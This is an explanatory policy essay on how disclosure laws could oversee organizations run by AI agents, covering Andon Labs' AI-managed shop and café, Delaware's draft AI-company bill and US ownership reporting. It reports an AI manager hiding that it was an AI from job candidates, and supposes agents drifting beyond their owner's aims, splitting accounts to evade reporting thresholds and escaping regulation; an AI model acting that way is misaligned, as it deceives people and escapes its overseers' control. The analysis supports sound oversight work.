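# Mandatory disclosure and the oversight of organizations run by AI

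## AI-run organizations, drift, and what a disclosure duty does

Mandatory disclosure laws require an organization, or someone who does business with it, to report specified facts to a public authority or the public. Governments use them to find out who owns companies, what traders hold and how much electricity a large plant will draw. Disclosure is fairly cheap for the state, which does not have to run the organization or even visit it. But it relies on the assumption that some human inside the organization knows the answers and will give them if the penalty for silence is high enough.

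AI-run organizations put that assumption in doubt. An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make day-to-day decisions without routine human approval. Humans may still own it, work in it and sign its documents, but they no longer make the daily decisions about what it buys or whom it hires, so a regulator who questions them may learn very little.

### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

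Such organizations exist, though the known ones are small. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games, opened in April 2026. Its manager is an AI agent called Luna, a language model that can act through software as well as produce text. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the startup behind the shop, Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease and instructed Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. Luna then designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes.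 Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was still losing money in September, though its employees were content.

Andon Market is AI-run in its stock and pricing, but less so in decisions about dismissing staff. In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker for the first time, someone who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it, and had only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told the agent to look up its own rules in its memory and asked whether the employee should still stay. Luna recommended dismissal only after that prompt, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. Stan notes that Andon Labs is also the formal employer of everyone in the shop.

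Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. That may well be right, but it matters little to a regulator, because a shop run for publicity still has a lease and a payroll, and must deal with a landlord and a tax office like any other shop.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, under an AI manager called Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and it later responded to a problem with spoiling tomatoes by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches (company account, quoted in Willison, 2026). Each of these businesses has a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with other agents under it for purchasing, logistics and customer messages (Fortune, 2026). When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job,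 screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. An earlier Andon Labs project, an AI-run vending machine, went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

None of these businesses could do much harm, but the law may soon allow larger ones. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) reports that Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, has a draft bill that would let AI agents serve as recognized company managers, though no legislator has introduced it yet.

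### Drift, fraud and mismanagement

Drift occurs when an organization comes to pursue aims that no responsible human chose or would approve. In an invented example, the owner of an apartment rental company has a group of AI agents manage it, with instructions to keep the buildings full and the returns steady. One agent finds that spare cash earns more in short-term trading than in repairs. Another rents computing capacity to improve the trading. Returns rise and the owner is pleased. After eighteen months, her company is mainly a trading firm, and its buildings are neglected. Each step followed from an instruction, but nobody chose the result, and the owner would object if someone explained it to her.

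If this had been a fraud, a finance director would have moved the cash, known where it went and written false accounts to hide it. Investigators could have uncovered what the director knew by offering an accomplice leniency, reading the director's email or protecting a colleague who came forward. Mismanagement is different again, because the organization still pursues the aim its owner set, but does it badly. Mona's eggs and the lapse over Luna's attendance policy are both examples of mismanagement.

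In another episode at Andon Market, Luna did not tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that saying so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. The summary lists this among the behavior problems the project revealed, so presumably nobody at the company had asked for it. This is not yet drift, because the shop's aims stayed the same. But the legitimate goal of hiring staff led to a practice of concealment that no human had chosen, and a long run of such changes in one direction would be drift.

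When an organization drifts, there may be nobody who can confess or who has a secret to report. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) considers the extreme case of legal entities with no human controllers. It builds on legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can give an algorithm the powers of a legal person by putting it in control of a limited liability company. LoPucki calls these entities harder to catch than human-controlled ones and "impossible to punish". The apartment company is a milder case because a court can fine its owner. A charge of lying against her would still fail, because she did not know about the drift.

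Staff may still notice symptoms. The baristas in Stockholm set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strange things Mona had ordered. But a shift in the business's purpose is hard to notice, unlike odd purchases. AI systems also leave records. Conversation logs from Andon Market show how much prompting Luna needed before it recommended the dismissal. Logs are a poor substitute for a confession, but they at least give a regulator with the right to demand them some evidence to examine.

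### Could institutions slip away gradually?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something like drift could happen to whole economies, states and cultures. In their view, these systems serve human wants as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems have never been able to run without people. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on the population they come from. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a stake in their prosperity, whereas rulers with oil revenue can more easily neglect it.

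Then suppose that AI does most work, and makes most decisions, better and more cheaply than people can. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. People have less labor to withhold and less money to spend, so they are less able to steer institutions deliberately, and institutions no longer depend on them. Where a market or a state already rewards conduct that harms people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. The damage also spreads from one part of society to another, as when companies that have replaced their workers spend the profits on lobbying for rules that favor replacement. In the end humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

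No AI system has to rebel for this drift to occur. It can happen, they write, while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Their argument is about civilization, but this part also applies to a single apartment company. If the company drifted in this way, an inspector who checked each of its agents against that agent's instructions would find nothing wrong.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI (AI that does not pursue what the humans in charge of it want) or leave power with a few humans rather than none. He argues that wages may vanish, but humans will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. Only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems are truthful, these people will learn that they are losing control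 in time to respond, and they will have strong reason to act together. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everybody, with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that because the process would be slow, people could deal with problems as they emerged. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a related argument from sociology, that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, movements and open conflict with which people have responded to disruptive technology since the Luddites.

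The objection is strong against the claim that all of humanity ends up powerless. It is weaker against drift in one organization, whose owner may have no advisers and no particular reason to ask questions while the returns are good. It also assumes that people can see the problems emerge. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume this, and they want somebody to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the scale of AI spending that no human supervises. Neither figure will be available unless someone reports it.

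### The parts of a disclosure regime

Regulators need organizations to be legible, meaning their records let an outsider tell who controls them and what they are doing. This does not necessarily require understanding the AI models inside. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On that view, a record of where the money goes may be more useful than a description of the software that spends it.

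A disclosure regime is a legal duty to report specified facts to a specified recipient. It has seven parts, which the apartment company can illustrate.

| Part | What it settles | For the apartment company |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the duty | Its trading passes a set value |
| Filer | Who must report | The company, its owner or its broker |
| Content | Which facts the report contains | The owner's name, its holdings, who approves its trades |
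| Recipient | Who gets the report | A company registry, a financial regulator, the public |
| Timing | When the report is due, and how often | At formation, every year, or within days of a change |
| Verification | How anyone checks it | Comparison with the broker's records, or no check at all |
| Penalty | What a late or false report costs | A fine, a lost license, a prosecution |

The trigger is often a reporting threshold, the size or level at which a duty begins. Thresholds spare small firms the paperwork, but they also show other firms how to avoid reporting by staying just below them. Flaws in what a report must contain can be harder to notice. If a form asked only for the company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, the answer would be true but useless, because it would name the same woman as before. If the only report is due at formation, it describes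 the company before anything went wrong.

A penalty for knowingly false statements does not apply to an owner who signs in good faith what her agents have prepared. Penalizing any false statement, whatever she knew, gives her a reason to check whether the statements are true, but it is also harsher on honest mistakes.

### Self-reports and third-party reports

A self-report is a report an organization files about itself. A third-party report comes from someone else who deals with the organization, such as its bank, cloud provider or electricity utility. Income tax is a familiar example of both, since the employee declares an income and the employer separately tells the tax office what it paid.

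Self-reports can miss fraud because the filer may lie. They can miss drift even when the filing is honest, because the AI system that drafts it may also run the business, working from the same records and the same mistaken idea of what the business is for. A bank can report that payments to a broker rose tenfold without understanding any of that, and leave others to investigate the reason.

Andon Market's website, for example, calls the shop San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and is signed "Luna, Owner". The website isn't a legal filing, and the line is probably there for charm, but anyone who relied on it to learn who is responsible for the business would be wrong. The landlord would know this, because the lease is in Andon Labs' name.

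Third parties also have limits. Each sees only part of the organization. A utility, for example, knows how much power the organization uses but nothing about its trades. Each third party also earns money from the customer it reports on. And a bank or cloud provider that is itself run by AI may be no better placed to notice something odd than the company it is supposed to watch.

### Four questions for every regime

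Disclosure regimes differ a great deal in subject and age, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

If only the company has a duty to file, its AI systems will often prepare the disclosure and a human will simply sign it. Making a named person accountable for the contents makes it more likely that a human will find out what the company does.

Checking a filing requires someone outside the organization who has an independent record, and an official who compares the two. If no official does, a contradiction between two government databases can go unnoticed for years. LoPucki observed in 2018 that governments, especially in the United States, could not determine who controls the entities they charter.

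How soon disclosure reveals a change depends on when reports are due and how fast the organization changes. The apartment company took eighteen months to become something else. An annual report on its holdings would have revealed the change partway through, and a report due within days of any large change might have revealed the first big transfer. AI agents that trade or contract at machine speed could bring about a similar change much faster.

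An AI-run organization may evade a disclosure duty even when no human means to deceive. An agent with orders to hold down costs may treat reporting as one more expense and split an account in two to stay under the threshold, much as Luna kept quiet about being an AI when saying so looked likely to lose it a recruit. Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to get around a restriction to grow with the value lost by complying. An organization can also leave its regulator. LoPucki warns that legal entities can do this quickly and easily by moving their registration. An apartment company can move its registration while its apartments stay where they are.

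## Delaware's draft register of companies managed by AI agents

The founders of an ordinary limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware file a certificate that gives the company's name, its registered office and its registered agent, a local firm that accepts legal papers for it. They do not have to name an owner or a manager. Delaware's draft bill would add a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose certificate must state that an AI agent runs it. The state's company database would then list the AI-run organizations that chose to register as AICs.

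The text, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2. The news site Spotlight Delaware reported that a state committee proposed it that month, and expected a legislator to introduce it in 2027. On November 19, 2026, Quinn reported that it was still a draft. Because it imposes a tax, it would need a three-fifths vote of the members of each house.

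AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial. An applicant would propose to test one business use of an AI agent. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State, whose office keeps the company register, could admit the applicant and exempt it from state rules listed in its application. Each test would have to finish within 24 months. The program would close 30 months after it starts, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment.

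### What the certificate contains

Section 81-201 lists the contents of the public certificate of formation:

- the company's name, which must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it
- the name of its member, meaning its sole owner
- the address of its registered office
- the name and address of its registered agent
- a statement that an AI agent manages the company and conducts its business
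- a statement of purpose

The certificate "may not include other information", so a company could not use it to name its human owner or the model that runs the company, even if it wanted to. This is odd for a disclosure law, but the rule is presumably meant to keep filings uniform.

The statement of purpose is the most useful item for a regulator worried about drift. It has to be a "reasonably detailed description" of the nature, purpose and scope of the business. If the company strays from it, the sandbox administrator (the Secretary of State or a designee) can suspend the test, and a court can dissolve the company. The member loses its protection from the company's debts if it allowed business that it "knew or should have known" fell outside the stated purpose, so an owner who doesn't monitor the company is also at risk.

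Suppose the apartment company had registered as an AIC to let apartments to corporate tenants. Its certificate would have become inaccurate when its agents moved the spare cash into trading. The member must promptly correct a certificate if either the member or the AIC knows it is out of date. Under section 81-103, the law presumes that an AIC knows whatever its AI agent knows or can work out, so the duty could arise before any human had noticed the change. The same presumption helps people who lose money by relying on a false filing, because they can recover only from someone who knew it was false. The company would usually count as knowing even if its owner did not.

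The draft's weak point is detecting when a company departs from its stated purpose. It imposes an annual tax of $1,000 but requires no annual public report, so the certificate could stay unchanged for the whole test. The law would treat the company's broker as knowing the stated purpose, because outsiders are presumed to know what is in public filings, but the broker has no duty to tell anyone that an apartment company has started to trade. The owner could also amend the purpose to include trading. The amendment would at least be public, and it would not by itself bring trading within the test that the committee approved. But the draft lets an agent sign filings for the member and does not require the agent to be human.

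### What stays private

Most of what an investigator would want is outside the certificate.

| Information | Where it is | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Member's name, statement of purpose, the fact of AI management | Certificate of formation | Anyone |
| End date of the test, liability shield, where to complain | Notice before any dealings | Trading partners |
| Name of the individual who acts for the member | Registered agent's files | The registered agent, and the state if it asks |
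| Summary of the AI agent's structure, abilities and training | Operating agreement | The member, and the administrator on request |
| A signed record of every action the agent takes | Company records | The member, and the administrator on request |
| Periodic reports and notices of adverse events | Filings with the administrator | The administrator, the committee and agencies they choose to share them with |

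The company records could be very good evidence. In the sandbox, a "record" includes everything the AI agent receives as input or creates as output. The applicant must keep business records about the test for at least two years after it ends, and must swear that the administrator may audit any relevant record. An auditor could follow the apartment company's money from the first transfer and read the instructions that led to it. But the draft sets no audit schedule and leaves the content of periodic reports and the definition of an adverse event to rules the committee has yet to write.

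The applicant must also swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its agent when the test ends, or sooner if the state suspends it. Its application must describe emergency measures for stopping unauthorized activity. The text does not require a demonstration. The administrator has ten business days to review an application and consult every agency whose rules it affects, and the committee normally decides within 30 days of filing, so a thorough technical check seems unlikely.

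Under Section 8011, Delaware's public-records law would not apply to records that the administrator and committee collect. The administrator and committee may share these records with other state agencies, federal agencies, foreign supervisors, grand juries and state auditors. Journalists and competitors would have to wait for the committee's final report, due within six months of the last test, or for any interim reports it chooses to publish. Quinn raises this exemption as a question of transparency. Secrecy may make applicants more candid with the state, but few people outside government could then compare a company's stated purpose with its conduct.

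Trading partners learn somewhat more than the public. Before dealing with one, an AIC must give:

- the owner's name, contact details and registration number
- notice that the test has state authorization and that a liability shield applies
- a statement that Delaware does not endorse the test
- the expected end date, with a warning that the test may stop sooner
- contact details for complaints to the administrator or the attorney general
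- notice that disputes go to Delaware's Court of Chancery

The list does not include a plain statement that an AI agent is in charge, though the company's name implies it. It also includes nothing about the agent's abilities or limits.

These trading partners must be legal entities, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. So a shop like Andon Market, which sells candles to passersby, apparently could not join.

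### Changing the agent and hiding the owner

An owner could replace the AI agent without any public filing, because the certificate states that an AI agent manages the company but not which one. The member may change the agent's structure, abilities and training, and needs to amend the private operating agreement only if the agreement's summary of the agent would become wrong. If the company has no agent, the member runs it and has 30 days to appoint another. A replacement would leave some private traces, since the member must keep signed records of its own actions and tell the registered agent within five days if the instructions for reaching the AI agent change. The public register would show the same certificate before and after, so outsiders could not connect a change in how the business was run to the new agent.

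The human owner is also hard to find. Chapter 81 of the Delaware House of Representatives draft allows an individual to be a member, but Chapter 80, which controls admission to the sandbox, accepts only entities organized in Delaware and defines "entity" to exclude individuals. The member on a new AIC's certificate would therefore always be another company, and if that company is an LLC, its certificate need not name an owner. Federal ownership reporting does not reveal the owner either, because it now exempts companies created in the United States.

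Each filing identifies its signer, the application names a contact person, and the registered agent holds the name of the member's representative, but any of these people could be an employee or a lawyer rather than an owner. The committee may ask applicants for more information, presumably including their owners' names, but the draft does not require it to. An owner could also sell the LLC that holds the AIC. The AIC's certificate would remain accurate because its member would still be the same LLC, even though a different person would own that LLC.

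The liability rules are also weaker when the member is an LLC. If the LLC loses its liability shield because it ignored a change of purpose, a creditor can reach its assets, but its owners have a shield of their own. The applicant must prove it has adequate capital, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The draft forbids one AIC from being the member of another, which prevents a direct chain but not one that runs through an ordinary company. An AIC could own an LLC if its stated purpose allowed it, and the LLC could then apply to be the member of a second AIC. Both certificates would be true, and neither would reveal the link. The committee could refuse the second application, but only if it asked who owned the LLC.

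### Who would join?

Admission is voluntary. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate attorney who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join is the liability shield, which he compared to that of any limited liability company. But the owner of an AI-run business can already form an LLC, which avoids the audits, the log of actions and the end date, so it is unclear why an owner would choose an AIC instead. Andon Labs runs its shop and café without one.

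An AIC does have advantages. As long as it has adequate capital, its member is not liable merely because the company was the member's instrument or agent. Plaintiffs use both arguments to hold the owners of ordinary companies liable. Applicants can also ask for exemptions from state regulations and licensing rules. Committee members told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which exemptions applicants would want.

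The likely applicants are therefore firms that want relief from a particular rule or protection from a risk they already see. The apartment owner would have no reason to apply because she has not noticed the change that would make registration useful. Delaware could learn a good deal from a voluntary register about firms willing to be studied, but a company's absence from it would not show whether AI agents manage that company.

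### The argument that legal form makes AI visible

The bill's sponsors think that registration will make AI activity visible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, claim that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. They argue that a ban would probably fail, and that without a legal way to operate, the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. In their view, giving an autonomous system a legal identity makes it "legible to law". Victims can then sue a company that has capital, and officials can monitor its conduct and shut it down. They add that the modern corporation was also controversial at first.

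A company with a name, a bank balance and an address for legal papers is much easier to sue than a piece of software. The log and the right to audit it would also let Delaware see how AI manages a company, which ordinary company law does not. But being able to sue a company doesn't reveal who controls it or whether its aims have changed. The argument that a ban would drive firms offshore also weakens the case for a voluntary scheme, because a firm willing to leave the country to escape a ban could more easily escape supervision by staying an ordinary LLC.

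The sponsors have interests of their own. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has told the state's AI Commission that a new type of entity would help. Delaware therefore has a financial reason to keep the form attractive to owners, some of whom value privacy, though this does not make the argument wrong.

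Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The draft partly addresses this by requiring the member to keep adding capital when the company runs short, a duty that creditors can enforce. How much this protects anyone depends on the minimum capital, which the Secretary of State would set later. The case for the shield would be stronger if owners had to identify themselves publicly in return for it.

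On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to ask for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement in the plan. According to TechSpot, Comer is concerned that an AI manager could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, and he warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

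### A register that names the humans

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a stricter form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an AIC, it could own property, make contracts and go to court while AI systems ran it, but its owners would have to be identifiable humans. The founders would disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with a sale of land.

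Each A-corp would hold a secret digital key, and a transaction would count as the company's only if it was signed with that key or with a more limited credential derived from it. A public registry would let a bank check the signature within milliseconds. Investigators could trace a suspicious payment through the credentials to the company and its owner. In everyday dealings the owner's name could stay hidden, much as a shop accepts a valid card without checking who holds it. Hiding the name is in tension with recording ownership publicly, and a legislature would have to decide who may look owners up.

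Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials, and a deceptive agent may present false ones. Some trading partners want anonymity themselves, and others would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents that act in public to register, and businesses to check the credentials of agents they deal with. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care. Either version would make a missing registration suspicious, which Delaware's draft cannot do.

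*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, applies the same standard to Argentina, whose government sent its Congress a bill for "automated companies" on May 29, 2026. Such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. The article calls this "A label, not a leash" because the bill has no registry, keys or disclosure of beneficial owners. Delaware's draft goes further by including audits and a power to shut a company down, but it doesn't require disclosure of beneficial owners either.

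The A-corp would make it easier to find an owner than to detect drift. The registry would record keys rather than the AI systems that hold them, so one agent could replace another without an outsider noticing. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop coherent goals, because badly organized ones will run out of money. Those goals would generally match the aims of the top AI managers, and the researchers concede that these aims can differ from the owner's. An owner might respond by taking the money out and closing the company, or might let a profitable AI manager spend some of the company's assets on its own aims.

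Arbel and colleagues suggest that the registry might also, as an optional feature, list what each key permits, such as which assets its holder may trade, up to what value and until what date. This could help because the apartment company's entry would then have changed on the day one of its agents first gained authority to trade securities, long before the trading outgrew the rents.

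## Beneficial ownership reporting and the US Corporate Transparency Act

Delaware does not require an ordinary LLC to name its owner, so an LLC could hide the human behind one of the proposed AI companies. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to end that kind of secrecy nationwide. The Act required most small companies to tell the Treasury which humans own or control them. This requirement took effect in January 2024, but the Treasury had lifted it for every US company by the end of March 2025. Only some foreign companies must still report, though a pending lawsuit could restore the original requirement.

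### The Act as first applied

The reporting duty covered corporations, LLCs and similar entities created by filing a document with a state or tribal office, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in a state. Companies reported to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of rules against money laundering. In 2022 FinCEN counted 32,556,929 companies that would have to report, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

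Under the Act, a beneficial owner is any individual who passes at least one of two tests:

- Ownership: the person owns or controls at least 25 percent of the company, directly or indirectly.
- Substantial control: the person is a senior officer, such as the president, chief executive or general counsel, does a similar job under another title, or directs the company in some other way.

A company could have several beneficial owners and had to report each one's full name, date of birth, address and the number of a passport or similar document. The report did not cover the company's line of business.

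The Act exempted 23 kinds of entity, including banks, insurers, listed companies and charities, mostly because another authority already knew who ran them. It also exempted "large operating companies", those with more than 20 full-time employees, more than $5 million a year in gross receipts and a physical office in the United States. FinCEN regarded such firms as less likely to launder money. An AI-run company could easily pass $5 million with almost no staff, so it would have had to report even when a conventional rival with the same receipts was exempt. If it had a US office, it could also have become exempt by hiring 21 full-time employees, even if none of them helped run the company.

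Companies that existed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025, to file their ownership reports. Those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30. Anyone who willfully failed to file, or willfully filed false information, risked a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, a criminal fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. An owner who signed a false report in good faith did not face these penalties, because the violation was not willful.

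The database was never open to the public. As GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) explains, the Act let FinCEN share reports with federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement; state, local and tribal police; financial regulators; and foreign authorities that applied through a federal agency. A bank could see a customer's report only if the customer agreed.

### The two tests in a company run by AI

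Suppose the apartment company had filed in 2024. Its owner meets the ownership test because she owns all of it. Its AI agents do the work of a chief executive and a finance director, but the report leaves them out because they are not individuals. Eighteen months later the company has become a trading firm, but its report is still accurate and no update is required.

The owner's name could still help indirectly. Officials from New York, California and Washington, D.C., told GAO that they had proposed or adopted ownership reporting largely to increase transparency and identify problem landlords. If tenants complained about the neglected buildings, a city inspector with access to such a register could call the owner, who might not have known about the trading until then. The register would only make it quicker to reach her once someone had complained.

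The substantial control test fails when an AI runs the company, although it seems better suited to AI-run organizations than the ownership test because it depends on who runs the company rather than who owns shares. If five passive investors each hold 20 percent of a firm and an AI agent runs it, no investor reaches the 25 percent ownership threshold and no human does a senior officer's job, so the firm may have no beneficial owner. FinCEN assumed in its guidance that every reporting company would have at least one individual in substantial control.

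A careful lawyer would probably name whoever can overrule or replace the agent. At Andon Market, that would be the people at Andon Labs who reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker. This is a sensible reading of the test, but a regulator reading the report could not distinguish a person who could intervene every day but never does from a working chief executive.

### From a passive founder to an AI that forms companies

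Andres Knobel, writing for the Tax Justice Network in 2025, distinguished four ways people might use AI to set up or control companies. The Act's tests produce different results for each.

| Situation | Ownership test | Substantial control test |
|---|---|---|
| A human registers and controls a company under an identity that AI invented | The human, but the report names someone who does not exist | The same |
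| A human controls companies that AI registers automatically | The human | The human |
| A human registers a company and leaves all control to AI | The founder, if she keeps at least 25 percent | Nobody, unless her power to intervene counts |
| AI registers a company and controls it | Possibly nobody | Nobody |

Knobel does not think invented identities or automated registration create a new kind of problem. An invented owner resembles a nominee, someone who lends a name to hide the real owner, although a registry may find it harder to spot a nominee who is fictional. Automated registration resembles the old trade in shelf companies, which people form in bulk to sell later.

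The passive founder is harder to classify. Knobel contrasts two founders. One writes a program to buy gold below one price and sell it above another, and still controls the company because the program follows fixed instructions. The other has no technical knowledge, pays for an AI system, and lets it make decisions that even its developers cannot predict, so she has no real influence over the business. The law could still treat her as the beneficial owner because she owns the shares, and could hold her liable. The Act's ownership test did treat such a shareholder as a beneficial owner.

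In the most extreme case, someone asks an open-source AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to form companies. That person may own no part of them. Registries could try to limit registration to humans with the kind of test that websites use to keep out software, but Knobel expects that AI may eventually pass these tests. A human could also take the test on the AI's behalf.

He compares this with circular ownership, an old trick. John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B, so each company owns the other and no human appears in the chain. Investigators can still find John because he runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts, but with an AI-controlled company the same inquiry leads to the AI. Investigators may also be able to find who pays for the AI's computing, though that person might not know what the AI has been doing.

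Knobel proposes adding benefit to the definition, so that a beneficial owner would include any human who gains from the company, especially financially. Colombia already counts the right to receive dividends. He reasons that people who use AI to create companies will want the money, so tracing it will lead to them. Registries would then need to collect details of a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. He also suggests that the law could hold those who benefit liable for harm the company causes.

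This definition would require all five passive investors to register. It would work less well if the company spent its earnings on more computing instead of paying dividends. It would also need limits, because employees, lenders and landlords all gain from a company in some way. In the apartment company, the person who benefits is the same owner as before, so a new definition would add nothing to the report, but the supporting records would add a great deal. If the company had to update a list of its assets and payments, the list would show cash moving from the repair budget to a broker.

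### Could the Act have found a company with no human controller?

LoPucki was more pessimistic in 2018, arguing that algorithms can lawfully control most types of legal entity in most countries, that governments do not know who controls companies, and that companies can easily move their registration. American states also compete to sell company charters, so a state that regulates strictly loses business. LoPucki saw this competition as a race toward "no meaningful regulation at all".

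Anonymity is central to LoPucki's argument. Most states register companies without asking who owns or controls them. Such a company gives an algorithm a legal identity that lets it sign contracts, hold property and deal with people without outsiders seeing that no human controls the company. LoPucki expects these entities to do best in crime, because that is where having no body to arrest helps most.

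From January 2024 until the rollback, the Act made LoPucki's point about competition between states much weaker. The reporting duty was federal, so a company could not escape it by moving from Delaware to Wyoming, and no state could attract companies by waiving it. Foreign companies that registered in a state also had to report.

To detect AI-run organizations, the Act relied on each company to report on itself, and FinCEN had not set up a routine way to verify that a named owner existed or was really in control. An algorithmic entity that reported honestly would have had no beneficial owner to list, and FinCEN could have searched for reports with that gap as a good first step in finding AI-run organizations. But an entity willing to lie could have entered the name of a stranger or of a person who never existed, and its report would have looked like millions of others. LoPucki's argument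 therefore still holds under the Act for entities that set out to hide. It is less convincing for companies like the apartment firm, which have a real owner and no reason to conceal her.

### How owners stay off registers

Human owners were evading ownership checks long before AI could help them. The simplest method is to use nominees. In one case GAO describes, the chief executive of a California financial firm directed others to open accounts as nominees to hide his control. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to running an unlicensed money transmitter. In another case, a leader of a money laundering organization linked to the Sinaloa cartel moved about $16.5 million in drug money with the help of a series of Wyoming shell companies. Shell companies have no real business, and each extra one in a chain gives investigators another owner to trace.

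Exemptions can also hide a company's owners. The Act exempted subsidiaries of exempt companies, so someone could have bought part of a bank's subsidiary and used the bank's exemption to stay unreported. FinCEN noticed this in 2022 and limited the exemption to subsidiaries that an exempt parent wholly owned or controlled.

An owner with 30 percent can drop out of the ownership test by giving 6 percent to a cousin. The substantial control test may still cover an owner who gives orders, but not one who leaves decisions to an AI agent. Some places use lower thresholds, such as 10 percent in Washington, D.C., and Alaska requires corporations to name anyone with 5 percent of the shares. Lower thresholds don't help when the real beneficiary owns no shares, as when investors use swaps to gain from a listed company's shares without holding them.

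Britain has had a public register of "persons with significant control" since 2016, so outsiders have been able to measure its errors. Its tests are much like the American ones, with a threshold of more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), by the campaign group Global Witness, found that more than 335,000 of the roughly four million companies on the register declared that they had no such person. Many of these declarations may have been true, since five equal shareholders would each hold only 20 percent. The report also found that more than 10,000 companies named a foreign company of a kind the rules did not allow, which is clearer evidence of non-compliance. These counts are a minimum, because false but plausible names do not stand out in the data.

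Companies House, which keeps the register, had little power to question filings until March 2024, when it gained powers to query and reject them. On November 18, 2025, it began to require identity checks for new directors and persons with significant control, with existing ones to follow over the next year. The checks make it much harder to register someone who does not exist, which is Knobel's first situation, and they require at least one real person to be involved when an AI forms a company. They do not establish that the verified person controls anything, so a paid nominee can pass, as can the owner of the apartment company.

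### The duty shrinks

The American register had no chance to build a comparable record. On December 3, 2024, four weeks before most companies had to file, a federal court in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. A second Texas court suspended the reporting rule in January. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, the Supreme Court lifted the first order on January 23, 2025, the second court lifted its own on February 18, and FinCEN then announced that companies had to report again. Twelve days later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or US companies.

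An interim rule issued on March 26, 2025 then exempted every company formed in the United States and allowed foreign companies to leave out any owner who was a US person. The number of companies that had to report fell from about 32.6 million to about 20,000, or 0.06 percent of the original total. (The main text of GAO's June 2026 report gives 124,000, but a footnote repeats the lower estimate.) The exemption depends on where a company was formed rather than on who owns it, so a foreigner can set up an LLC in Delaware and report nothing.

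The final rule, effective August 14, 2026, made these exemptions permanent. It also exempted foreign companies from having to name US persons who help them register. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), a review of the rule's procedure, concluded that FinCEN had no valid ground for waiving the 60-day delay that normally applies to major rules.

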